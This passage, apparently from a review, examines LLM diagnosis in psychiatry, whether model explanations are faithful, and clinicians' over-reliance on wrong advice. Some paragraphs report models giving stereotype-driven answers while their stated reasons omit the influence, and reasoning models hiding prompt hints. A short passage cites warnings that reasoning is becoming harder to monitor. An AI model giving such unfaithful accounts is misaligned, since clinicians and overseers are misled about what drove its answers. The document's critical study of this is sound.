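The three commercial models in the table often gave only one diagnosis when the evidence left two open. Qwen, whose weights are public, tended to give both diagnoses even when the deciding detail ruled one out. The models did well on the cases with the deciding detail when the researchers told them to choose exactly one answer. Apparently, they could apply the rules but were poor at judging how many diagnoses the evidence supported.

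The commercial models' mistake is the harder one for someone reading an LLM's reasons to notice. A paragraph supporting a diagnosis of psychotic depression can accurately list the patient's low mood, poor sleep and the voice they hear, and read just as well whether or not anyone has ruled out schizoaffective disorder. If that step is missing, the psychiatrist has to notice the omission.

The scoring is strict because a model that names only one of two possible diagnoses gets no credit, even though a working psychiatrist might also write down one provisional diagnosis. LLMs wrote the cases from the rules. Two experts reviewed a sample of 220 and rated the ambiguous ones lowest for diagnostic validity, though still above 4 out of 5.

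### Rating symptoms from an interview

Before choosing between diagnoses, a psychiatrist has to decide from an interview which symptoms are present. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with clinicians on this step. A trained simulated patient acted in three filmed interviews, one each for depression, mania and schizophrenia. At three German hospitals, 108 clinicians watched one or more of the videos and rated 100 symptoms as present, absent or not assessable. Most were residents, and their median experience in psychiatry was three years. Ten LLMs rated the same symptoms from transcripts, and a panel of three expert trainers set the reference answers.

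GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best. The table shows GPT-5.1's results, using the majority rating from three runs for each symptom.

| Interview | Average clinician | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 79% | 81% |
| Mania | 68% | 76% |
| Schizophrenia | 58% | 60% |
| Overall | 68% | 72% |

None of the differences for single interviews was significant after correction for multiple tests. Clinicians did better as a group than they did individually on average. If the most common clinician rating for each symptom counts as the group's answer, the group was wrong on 69 of 300 ratings and GPT-5.1 on 84.

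The clinicians and GPT-5.1 made different mistakes. In 44 of the group's 69 errors, the clinicians rated a symptom present or absent when the panel thought the interview didn't allow a judgment. GPT-5.1's most common error, 28 of 84, was to call a symptom "not assessable" when the panel considered it absent. Some of its caution was reasonable, because nine of the symptoms, such as blunted affect and motor restlessness, have to be seen to be rated. It got none of those nine right in the schizophrenia interview.

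GPT-5.1 was too hesitant in Lenz and colleagues' study and too decisive in *MENTALBENCH*. The answer format may explain part of the difference, since Lenz and colleagues let the model answer "not assessable" for every symptom. A tool that asks the model about each symptom separately, and allows that answer, would show the psychiatrist which symptoms to ask the patient about. The model's reasons would also be easier to check, because a reader can compare the justification for one symptom with one definition and a few lines of transcript. Lenz and colleagues published GPT-5.1's justification for each rating, so readers can make this comparison for their study.

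The researchers also simulated using GPT-5.1 to settle disagreements between clinicians. Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 35.5 percent of ratings. Choosing one of their two answers at random was right 41 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the interview. Using GPT-5.1's rating instead raised this by 27 percentage points for depression, 25 for mania and 11 for schizophrenia. Using a board-certified clinician's rating raised it by 21, 22 and 18 points, although only three such clinicians had rated the schizophrenia interview. No clinician saw the model's ratings, so the simulation assumes that everyone would accept them.

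Developers have released newer models since these studies, including GPT-6 Astra. The newer models may well be more accurate, but that would not by itself make their written reasons more faithful.

### Reasons that cite quotations and criteria

Some developers try to make an LLM's reasons checkable by tying each one to something the patient said and to a criterion in the diagnostic manual. *Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy* (Ozgun, Donatelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built from three LLM programs. The first plays a therapist and works through a 23-item DSM-5 screening questionnaire in conversation. The second plays a client with an assigned disorder. The third reads the transcript, retrieves five relevant passages from the DSM-5, and writes a diagnosis with an explanation. It can tag symptoms and quotations so that a reader can trace them.

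The researchers generated 2,000 conversations with each of four models. Qwen-QwQ, a reasoning model, had the highest diagnostic accuracy, at 70 percent. To assess explainability, the researchers picked one transcript per model at random and counted the marks in its explanation.

| Model | Symptom tags | Quotations | Cites DSM criteria | Numbered steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-QwQ | 11 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
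| Mistral Saba | 7 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4 | 0 | No | No |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 29 | 0 | No | No |

One transcript out of 2,000 is weak evidence of how a model usually explains itself. The counts also don't measure whether the marked statements are true. Ozgun and colleagues call Qwen-QwQ's explanation ideal, but a psychiatrist who read it closely would object. It bases a diagnosis of schizophreniform disorder, a psychotic illness shorter than schizophrenia, on three weeks of auditory hallucinations. The DSM-5 normally requires symptoms to last at least a month. It also requires two kinds of psychotic symptom, and the printed summary gives only one. The explanation also relies on a normal toxicology panel. A screening questionnaire doesn't include a drug test, so either the simulated client mentioned a result or the model made it up. A link to the relevant line in the transcript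 would let readers check whether the client mentioned it.

Qwen-QwQ's explanation included the duration and the names of the criteria, so a reader can find the mistake in a minute. Llama 4 Scout's explanation was only that the symptoms seemed consistent with mood and anxiety criteria, which leaves the psychiatrist almost nothing to check. This is a good argument for explanations like Qwen-QwQ's, though the researchers give a different one.

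Giving a model the manual's text doesn't ensure that the model applies it well. When Lenz and colleagues added official symptom definitions to the prompt, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 70 to 72 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 67 to 62 percent, and average accuracy across all ten models fell slightly.

Software can do some of the checking. Yuan, Tamo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis*, had LLMs extract symptoms from a dialogue, match them to candidate disorders, and go through the criteria and exclusions before giving a diagnosis. A second program then scored the explanation against the DSM-5. It split the explanation into claims and gave each one 2 points if the manual supported it, 1 if it went beyond the manual, 0 if nothing matched, and −1 if it contradicted the manual. It multiplied each claim's points by a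 measure of how closely the claim's wording and terms matched the manual, then added the results and used the logistic function to convert the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

The program adds up the claims' scores instead of averaging them, which gives long explanations an advantage. Suppose every claim has a match of 0.5. An explanation with one supported claim has a sum of 1 and scores 0.73. An explanation with four supported claims and one claim that contradicts the manual has a sum of 3.5 and scores 0.97. A second component, which rates whether the whole argument follows the DSM-5's rules, might catch the contradiction, but it relies on an LLM to apply the rules.

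The step-by-step method raised Gemini's accuracy from 0.79 to 0.88 on the depression dialogues. The diagnoses counted as correct there came from another LLM, GPT-4o-mini, so the figures measure agreement between models. On a second set of dialogues, about physical illnesses and with established diagnoses, the method raised Claude's accuracy from 0.57 to 0.69.

An explanation that agrees with the DSM-5 may still misdescribe how the model reached its diagnosis. The scoring program compares the model's text with the manual, and neither contains the calculation that produced the diagnosis.

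### "More transparent" suicide prediction

Suicide risk has no criteria to compare the reasons with. In *Reasoning language models for more transparent prediction of suicide risk*, McCoy and Perlis (2025) applied a small reasoning model to the discharge notes of medical and surgical patients at two Massachusetts hospitals. They identified 1,995 adults, out of 458,053, who later died by suicide or accident, including accidents because death certificates misclassify some suicides. They matched each person who died with five others of similar age, sex, ethnicity, insurance and physical health.

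The model, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, was small enough to run on an ordinary Apple computer, so the notes never had to leave the hospital. The prompt contained a list of known risk and protective factors, with instructions to act as a psychiatrist and give a risk between 0 and 1.

The researchers used the c-statistic to measure how well the scores ranked patients. It is similar to the AUC but accounts for when people died. The reasoning model scored 0.64, as did the same Llama model without the reasoning training. GPT-4o, a much larger model, had scored 0.67 in earlier work. These figures aren't comparable with the AUCs of the health-record models, because the matching meant age and sex couldn't help the LLMs rank patients. McCoy and Perlis conclude that neither their model nor GPT-4o is accurate enough for clinical use.

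The model was "more transparent" in the sense that it produced a chain of thought the researchers could save and study. They used a statistical method to sort the words in these texts into 25 topics, then checked which topics were associated with deaths and with wrong predictions. Reasoning about substance abuse was more common for patients who died. A topic about injuries from falls was associated with wrong predictions, which could help a developer decide where to look for problems.

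However, the method counts words and ignores negation, so the topics show what the model wrote about but not what it concluded. For example, the topic "lethal means" was more common for patients who survived, perhaps because the model wrote that they had no access to a gun.

McCoy and Perlis did not test whether the reasoning affected the risk score. They could have deleted a sentence about alcohol from a note, run the model again, and checked whether the score fell. The equal c-statistics don't show whether it did, since two models can rank patients equally well overall while giving particular patients very different scores.

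The prompt asked for the risk score first and a list of risk and protective factors after it. The chain of thought came before both, so it could have influenced the score. The list came after the score and couldn't have affected it, but a clinician who saw "0.4: recent relapse, lives alone" would naturally assume that those factors had produced the 0.4.

### Testing whether the reasons are faithful

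Researchers can test a model's stated reasoning without looking inside the network. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to change the input and check whether the reasoning changes with the output.

A test for psychiatry might start with a vignette that fits two diagnoses. The researcher makes two copies that differ only in one detail that shouldn't decide between the diagnoses, such as whether the patient is Black or White, and asks the model to diagnose the patient in each copy and give its reasons. If the diagnosis changes, the researcher checks whether the reasons mention the patient's ethnicity as a factor.

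| | Reasons cite ethnicity | Reasons don't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis changes** | The model disclosed the influence | The reasons left out something that affected the diagnosis |
| **Diagnosis stays the same** | The stated reason may have had no effect | No sign of an influence |

One pair of cases that differ only in the patient's ethnicity proves little, because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a researcher tests 100 pairs and the diagnosis changes in 30, while rerunning identical copies changes it in only 3. Ethnicity then accounts for most of the changes. If the LLM's written reasoning gives ethnicity as a reason in only 2 of the 30, it omits ethnicity's influence nearly every time. The researcher also has to check whether the reasoning uses ethnicity to explain the diagnosis or only to describe the patient, as in "This 17-year-old Black girl has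 lost weight."

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, carried out the first two steps on a large scale. They wrote 1,152 vignettes, half of them clear cases of anorexia nervosa and half ambiguous. Each began with a short description of the patient's gender, ethnicity, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence. The vignettes in a matched pair differed in one of these details and had identical clinical text. Ten models from five developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model, each gave one diagnosis per vignette.

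The models diagnosed anorexia in almost all the clear cases, however the patient was described, but in the ambiguous cases their diagnoses depended heavily on the description.

| Patient described as | Anorexia nervosa | Major depressive disorder |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25% | 25% |
| Black | 16% | 62% |
| Latine | 7% | 71% |
| Asian | 46% | About 15% (implied by the study's totals) |

The paper states that Black patients were over six times more likely than White patients to receive a depression diagnosis, but six is an odds ratio. The rate was 2.5 times as high, which is still a very large difference. Since the clinical text was the same, the diagnosis must have changed in at least 37 of every 100 comparisons between a White patient and an otherwise identical Black patient. Diagnoses also differed by gender. The models never diagnosed depression in 720 answers about White women, but the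 figures imply that they did so in about half of the answers about White men. Random variation can't explain differences of this size, because 97.5 percent of the diagnoses stayed the same when the researchers reran a sample of vignettes with eight of the models at a slightly different randomness setting.

The study shows that the models were inconsistent, but not which diagnoses were wrong. In one of the published ambiguous vignettes, a withdrawn patient with a poor appetite denies any preoccupation with food or weight. Many psychiatrists would consider depression more likely than anorexia, so the models may have come closer to the right answer for Black patients than for White ones.

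McCalla and colleagues did not carry out the third step. Their prompt told the models to give a single diagnosis without explanation, which made the answers easy to compare. The study therefore does not show whether the models' explanations would have mentioned ethnicity. Requiring a single diagnosis may also have exaggerated the differences, since a model allowed to list both disorders might have given similar lists for everyone. The researchers did not test GPT-5 or Google's models, and replication on newer systems would show whether the bias persists.

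Other studies suggest that the stated reasons would often have left out what influenced the answer. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave answers driven by social stereotypes, then justified them without mentioning the feature that had influenced the model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported a similar problem in 2025. In that work, which Sarma and colleagues cite, reasoning models often failed to mention direct hints in their prompts.

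Psychiatric notes often hint at a diagnosis. If a family doctor's referral letter reads "?bipolar", an LLM might adopt that diagnosis because of the letter but cite only the patient's symptoms to justify it. The psychiatrist would think she had two independent opinions, even though the LLM's was partly based on the family doctor's.

Tests on general medical cases have found related problems. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic description to otherwise unchanged cases altered 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3 percent. Sometimes the explanation changed while the answer stayed the same. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested how often the medical concepts that LLMs cited had driven their answers. Symptoms had the lowest rate, at 19.2 percent of the 156 cited. This is worrying for psychiatry, where explanations consist mostly of symptoms.

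A low figure like this doesn't always mean that the reasons are false. A patient with seven of the nine depression symptoms would still meet the criteria if any one of them disappeared, so a test that removes one symptom at a time could make all seven look irrelevant. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) addresses this problem by changing a clinically important fact in a case, then checking whether the chain of thought mentions the new fact and whether the answer changes. In 98.5 percent of the edits that clinicians reviewed, the original answer was still defensible, so an unchanged answer alone proves little. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the new fact either, the model has probably ignored it.

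Reading the chain of thought may also become less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that oversight is getting more difficult. According to a Chinese news report on its tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved math problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes to solve. For earlier models, the figure was 6 minutes.

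### What a psychiatrist can check by reading

Suppose an LLM diagnoses major depressive disorder with psychotic features in the 28-year-old patient and gives four reasons. The psychiatrist can still make good use of those reasons if she treats them as a list of claims about the patient and the manual.

| The model's reason | How she checks it | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| The patient said she "can't see the point of anything" | Searches the notes for the quotation | It is there |
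| Hearing voices only during depression fits this diagnosis | Compares it with the DSM-5-TR | The rule is right |
| The patient hears the voice only when depressed | Looks for it in the notes | Nobody has asked |
| The patient has never had a manic episode | Looks for it in the notes | The patient denied it, but nobody asked her family |

The third reason is the most useful, although the model invented it, because it leads the psychiatrist to the question that distinguishes psychotic depression from schizoaffective disorder. The fourth shows her how weak the evidence against bipolar disorder is. She can make these checks without understanding neural networks, and they work equally well whether or not the reasons reflect how the model reached its answer.

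She can't tell from the written reasoning whether the voice counted for more than the low mood, whether the model would have given the same diagnosis to a man, or whether it simply based the diagnosis on the word "depression" in the referral letter. Asking the model to explain further would only produce more text, which wouldn't answer these questions either.

A clinician could delete the referral letter from a model's input and run the model again. If the diagnosis changed, she would have reason to suspect that the letter had influenced it, and repeating the test a few times would make this more convincing. But she would first have to think of testing the letter, and each rerun tests only the detail she has changed. Auditors can change many details across hundreds of cases and count how often the diagnosis changes.

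A psychiatrist can only partly check the model's use of the notes from the reasons it gives. She can find an invented quotation in seconds with a text search. But if the model has left out a nurse's remark that the patient was talking to a voice last spring, when her mood was fine, the psychiatrist will find the omission only by reading the notes.

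## An experiment with right and wrong advice on antidepressants

A psychiatrist who could catch a tool's mistake by reading its reasons may still miss it in practice. Researchers can measure how often wrong advice misleads clinicians by deliberately giving them some. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) did this with antidepressants in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They showed US clinicians invented patients with depression, gave them computer advice that was wrong a third of the time, and scored the clinicians' drug choices.

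### How the experiment worked

Of the 220 clinicians, 195 (89 percent) worked in psychiatry and most of the rest in primary care. They had typically prescribed antidepressants for about ten years. The researchers recruited them through social media and word of mouth over two days in August 2019 and gave each a $20 gift card.

The researchers based all the scenarios on five short vignettes. Each described a patient in their thirties or early forties who had already tried an SSRI (the class of antidepressants that includes sertraline) without success. The patient also had one condition that made certain drugs a poor choice and another that had no bearing on the decision. Every clinician worked through 17 scenarios in random order, five without advice and twelve with it. The researchers changed the patient's name and age each time they reused a vignette.

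The advice listed five drugs, each with a predicted chance that the patient would stay on it for at least three months and a predicted risk that they would stop taking it. In eight of the twelve scenarios, the top drug was one that experts considered a best choice. In the other four, the researchers replaced it with a poor choice and left the rest of the list unchanged. For example, they put venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure further, at the top of the list for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. The researchers wrote all the advice themselves, rather than generating it with a model, so that they could control which recommendations were wrong.

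The recommendation came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- **None.** The clinician saw only the list.
- **Placebo.** A sentence stated that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnostic codes.
- **Features.** The screen highlighted four items in the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. This looked like a feature attribution, but there was no model to attribute anything to.
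- **Prescribing rules.** The screen showed expert-written rules that applied to the patient, such as favoring sedating drugs for someone with insomnia.

Each clinician saw every kind of explanation with two right recommendations and one wrong one.

To score the answers, five psychopharmacologists rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as 1 (best choice), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst). The most common rating became the drug's score, so a clinician who always picked a best choice would average 1.

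### What right and wrong advice did

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without advice | 0.357 |
| Clinicians with advice | 0.356 |
| – when the advice was right | 0.384 |
| – when the advice was wrong | 0.299 |
| The simulated model alone | 0.667 |

Advice made no difference overall, because the gains and losses canceled out. Two-thirds of the recommendations were right and one-third were wrong, so the combined score is

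(2/3 × 0.384) + (1/3 × 0.299) = 0.356.

The fall to 0.299 with wrong advice was statistically significant, but the rise to 0.384 with right advice was not. If we take both changes as measured, wrong advice lowered the score by 0.058 and right advice raised it by 0.027. A tool would then have to be right about 68 percent of the time to keep the average score from falling. Even a perfect tool would raise the score only to 0.384 if clinicians responded to it in the same way.

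The gain was small because clinicians turned down most of the good advice. Choosing a correctly recommended drug scored 1, so with an average of 0.384, they chose it at most 38 percent of the time. Someone who accepted every recommendation, including the errors, would have scored 0.667. By the experts' scoring, clinicians lost about twenty times as many points by turning down good advice as they did because of bad advice.

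Distrust of computers may explain some of this. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) asked 83 Canadian psychiatrists and residents to rate treatment recommendations for a depressed patient. The participants rated correct recommendations lower when they believed the recommendations came from AI rather than another psychiatrist. The supposed source made no clear difference to their ratings of incorrect recommendations.

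Over-reliance was less common in the antidepressant experiment, but it did happen. Wrong advice would cause a fall of 0.058 if it turned about one answer in 17 from a best choice into a worst one, or one in nine from fair to worst. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which tested computer advice in pathology, found a similar frequency, about 7 percent, of errors that probably wouldn't have happened without the advice. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it appeared to make them more severe.

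The clinicians choosing antidepressants were about as confident with wrong advice as with right advice or none. On a five-point scale, their confidence averaged 3.67 without advice, 3.65 with right advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. They rated wrong advice as slightly less helpful than right advice (3.40 against 3.52), so some of them probably sensed a problem with it.

### What the explanations did

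| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The kind of explanation made no significant difference when the advice was right. When clinicians received wrong advice with a feature explanation, they scored 0.262, significantly below the 0.357 they scored without advice.

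Jacobs and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations can make over-reliance worse. But the clinicians who got no advice saw neither the wrong recommendation nor the explanation. To isolate the effect of the explanation, we have to compare the 0.262 with the 0.298 that clinicians scored when they saw wrong advice with no explanation. The paper reports no significant difference between any of the explanation types. The gap of 0.036 is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Wrong advice alone accounts for most of the fall from 0.357 (0.059 of the 0.095 points).

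The experiment therefore shows neither that the feature explanation caused the harm nor that such explanations are safe. Each clinician gave only one answer for each kind of explanation with wrong advice, so there were at most 220 answers to compare. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.036 would take well over a thousand answers for each kind of explanation.

A feature explanation might mislead a clinician. If the screen lists "hypertension" among the reasons for recommending venlafaxine, a hurried psychiatrist may assume that the tool has already allowed for the patient's blood pressure. A prescribing rule that warns against the drug in patients with heart disease would instead lead the psychiatrist to question the recommendation. When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored highest if they saw prescribing rules, but this could also be due to chance.

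### Who followed the advice

Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those who said they were extremely familiar with it.

Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning used the advice less, but the other results don't fit the idea that they knew when to distrust it. They chose worse drugs on average, were more confident in their choices, and rated the advice as more helpful.

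The 5 percent figure is suspiciously low, close to the 4 percent or so expected from someone picking at random from the 24 drugs. A skilled prescriber who never looked at the advice would match it fairly often, because most of the recommended drugs were the experts' best choices. Some of the 45 people who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning may have clicked through the scenarios to get the gift card. If so, their answers lowered the averages and made the effects of both right and wrong advice look smaller.

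### How far the results apply to real clinics

The scoring is open to question. A clinician who chose a merely "fair" drug for every patient would have scored 0.5, yet these experienced prescribers averaged 0.357 without advice. Careless answers may explain part of this. The five experts, who all worked in the northeastern United States, may also have had preferences that many competent psychiatrists don't share. Choosing an antidepressant involves a lot of trial and error, and about a third of patients are still not in remission after trying up to four drugs. Finding out which drug would have worked requires a trial with real patients, because the score is based on expert opinion.

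The researchers also set the simulated model's error rate, making one in every three recommendations wrong. A real model might be wrong more or less often, and its errors might cluster in one kind of patient. The deliberate errors were drugs that the experts rated as poor choices. Subtler mistakes might be harder to spot but do less harm.

The screen presented each recommendation as the work of a different model. This kept clinicians from forming a view of any one model's accuracy, because such a view would have complicated the results. In a clinic, a psychiatrist would use the same tool for months. She might notice that it keeps recommending venlafaxine for people with high blood pressure, or she might get used to accepting its suggestions.

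The vignettes also stated the important condition clearly, whereas in a real record it might appear only in a cardiologist's letter from three years ago. But a psychiatrist with a real patient can ask questions, and has more reason to be careful than someone filling in an online survey.

Clinicians in the experiment had to choose a drug in every scenario, so rejecting the advice took little extra work. It would take more work in a prescribing system that fills in the recommended drug automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labeling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favorable view of AI.

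### When clinicians want an explanation

In a 2021 follow-up study, some of the same researchers interviewed 14 primary care clinicians at an academic medical center about what they would want from an antidepressant tool, and showed them prototypes (Jacobs, He and colleagues, *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*). None were psychiatrists, but most Americans with mental health problems first get treatment in primary care.

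The first prototype predicted whether a patient would stop taking their medication, and included a chart of the features behind the prediction. Most of the clinicians found the chart unnecessary. One said the features felt "a little random" and doubted they would affect treatment. Appointments in US primary care average about 20 minutes, and the clinicians said they had no time to decide whether to trust a tool for each patient. They wanted to make that decision once, based on randomized trials and whether their colleagues used the tool. The researchers replaced the chart with a link to information about how they had validated the model.

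Clinicians became more interested in explanations when the second prototype surprised them. It predicted a high risk that a middle-aged patient who seemed fairly healthy would stop treatment. It also suggested nortriptyline, an older antidepressant that one clinician said they would rarely consider even as a third choice. Most clinicians abandoned recommendations that they couldn't reconcile with what they knew. The researchers therefore suggest that tools explain on demand how and why a recommendation departs from clinical guidelines.

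This would take less of a clinician's time than explaining every prediction. But a clinician will only ask for an explanation if the advice looks odd. Venlafaxine is a common next step after an SSRI fails, so a doctor who had overlooked the patient's heart disease would see nothing unusual in the recommendation. To catch that error, the software itself would have to check the drug against the guideline and the patient's record, and show the conflict without being asked.

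### Do explanations make wrong advice more persuasive?

A larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested whether explanations make wrong advice about skin diseases more persuasive. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports two experiments. In one, 623 people without medical training each judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. A model gave an answer for every photograph and was right about 10 of the 12.

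The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's prediction alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or a written explanation. The table shows by how many percentage points the advice raised or lowered participants' accuracy.

| What participants saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
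| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Wrong advice did significantly more harm with a written explanation than without one. The antidepressant experiment was too small to settle this comparison. Overall, written explanations helped more than the prediction alone (a gain of 7.7 points, compared with 4.8), because the model was usually right. By these figures, written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone if the model were right less than about 58 percent of the time.

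The written explanations could not have been faithful, because an LLM, GPT-4V, wrote them after a separate model had made the diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V the image and the diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain that diagnosis. It could cite a visible feature even when the diagnosis was wrong, since an unusual but harmless mole may well have an irregular border.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin diseases and typed in their answers. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu argues in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced person may treat it as part of the evidence.

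That may be true, but wrong advice could only spoil diagnoses that the physicians would otherwise have got right, and there were few of those. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time. Each physician saw about 2.5 images with wrong advice, or roughly 380 across all physicians. If they were as accurate on these images as on the others, they would have diagnosed only about 44 correctly on their own, spread over eight versions of the experiment.

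Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

### Specialists who had more to lose

In another experiment, physicians in dermatology did abandon correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with an LLM's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong. In 17 of these (35 percent), the physician gave up the correct answer after seeing the LLM's.

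The physicians also judged whether each citation supported the LLM's answer. This table shows how often they kept a correct answer when the LLM's advice was wrong, and how often they corrected a mistake when it was right.

| | Kept own correct answer | Adopted the LLM's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saw at least one citation as supportive | 8 of 23 (35%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Saw no citation as supportive | 23 of 25 (92%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

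Reading the sources was generally useful, since the LLM was right more often when its citations seemed to support its answer. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians gave up a correct one. We can't be sure that the citations caused this, because the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, and a physician who already found the LLM's answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it. The counts for wrong advice are also small.

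Explanations have helped specialists in at least one experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw a step-by-step explanation from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without any AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers credit the explanations with helping radiologists catch errors. But part of the benefit may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it explained its diagnosis step by step and in 75 percent when it gave the standard answer.

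### Withholding or delaying the advice

If clinicians often fail to notice wrong advice, developers could design tools to withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this idea with 259 US clinicians who made treatment decisions for hospital patients. Wrong predictions made the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. When the researchers withheld those predictions, the clinicians no longer overtreated patients more than they had without AI, but they more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. They may have taken the lack of a prediction to mean that nothing was wrong.

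Another option is to make clinicians decide before they see the advice. Xu and colleagues recommend this because physicians seemed to defer more when the model's diagnosis came first. They called a physician "deferential" if the physician misdiagnosed every image that the model misdiagnosed. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. But each group had only about 19 physicians, so the difference was about four people. The physicians' final accuracy was also much the same in either order.

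## Psychiatrists given a second opinion from a model

van Dee, Kia and colleagues (2025), in *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, also had clinicians decide before they saw the advice. They tested a model that predicts recovery from a first episode of psychosis. Unlike the right choice of antidepressant, recovery is something researchers can check afterwards.

### Predicting who will recover

The 24 participants were 12 psychiatrists and 12 residents, all with at least a year's experience working with severe mental illness. Each read pre-treatment information about 22 of 66 patients from a European drug trial. For each patient, they estimated the percentage chance of each of two outcomes after ten weeks. Symptomatic remission meant that the main symptoms of psychosis had become mild or disappeared. Functional remission meant a score of at least 71 out of 100 on a scale of everyday functioning,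 which indicates mild difficulties at most.

The participants then saw the model's prediction for the same patient, labelled uncertain, certain or definite, and could change their own. They saw no reasons for the model's prediction, and nobody could have followed its calculation, because the model is a neural network with 229 inputs.

The certainty label was meant to help clinicians decide when to rely on a prediction. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* (van Opstal, Kia and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The software runs the network many times on the same patient's data, each time with a random part of the network switched off. If the answers vary a lot, the software treats the prediction as uncertain and moves it toward the middle, so a predicted 100 percent chance of remission can fall as low as 60 percent. The developers suggest that clinicians ignore uncertain predictions and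 look for other information.

The table shows the share of correct predictions, counting any estimate above 50 percent as a prediction of remission. The last row follows from the study's other figures.

| | Symptomatic remission | Functional remission |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists before seeing the model's prediction | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Psychiatrists after seeing it | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Model alone | 0.50 | 0.79 |
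| Predicting "no remission" for everyone | 0.56 | 0.88 |

The paper's abstract swaps the psychiatrists' and the model's figures for functional remission. Participants changed roughly 260 of their 1,056 predictions, about a quarter. Some changed none, and others changed up to 77 percent. Accuracy hardly moved because about as many changes went in the wrong direction as in the right one. Residents did as well as psychiatrists.

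### Did the psychiatrists under-rely on the model?

The functioning result looks like under-reliance. A psychiatrist who had copied the model would have been right 79 percent of the time instead of 72 percent. This seven-point gap means that in at least 7 of every 100 cases, the model was right and the psychiatrist's first prediction was wrong. Psychiatrists could have corrected those mistakes by accepting the advice, but their accuracy after seeing it was still 72 percent.

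There are good reasons to doubt that they missed much, though. The difference between the model and the psychiatrists was not statistically significant and amounts to about one and a half patients out of 22. Judging by the study's percentages, only 8 of the 66 patients reached functional remission. The model predicted it for 14 patients and the average psychiatrist for the equivalent of about 19, so both were too optimistic, the model less so. The model was hardly better than the psychiatrists at distinguishing patients who recovered from those who didn't. Its balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight, was 0.66, compared with 0.65 for the psychiatrists.

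Knowing how few of these patients were likely to regain good functioning might have helped the psychiatrists more than the model did. All 66 patients came from the second phase of the trial, which enrolled only people whose symptoms had not remitted after four weeks on a first drug. About one in eight such patients regains good functioning by week ten, and someone who knew this would have made fewer optimistic predictions. A psychiatrist could also check that figure against other studies, which she can't do with the output of a neural network.

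The same data contain a clear case of over-reliance. In one of the three groups of patients, only one person reached functional remission. The published figures imply that five of the eight psychiatrists who read about this patient correctly predicted remission at first. After they saw the model's incorrect prediction, only one of the eight predicted remission, so at least four had given up a correct answer. This is a single patient, but it shows that an average can stay the same even when many psychiatrists change their predictions.

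### A model with nothing to add

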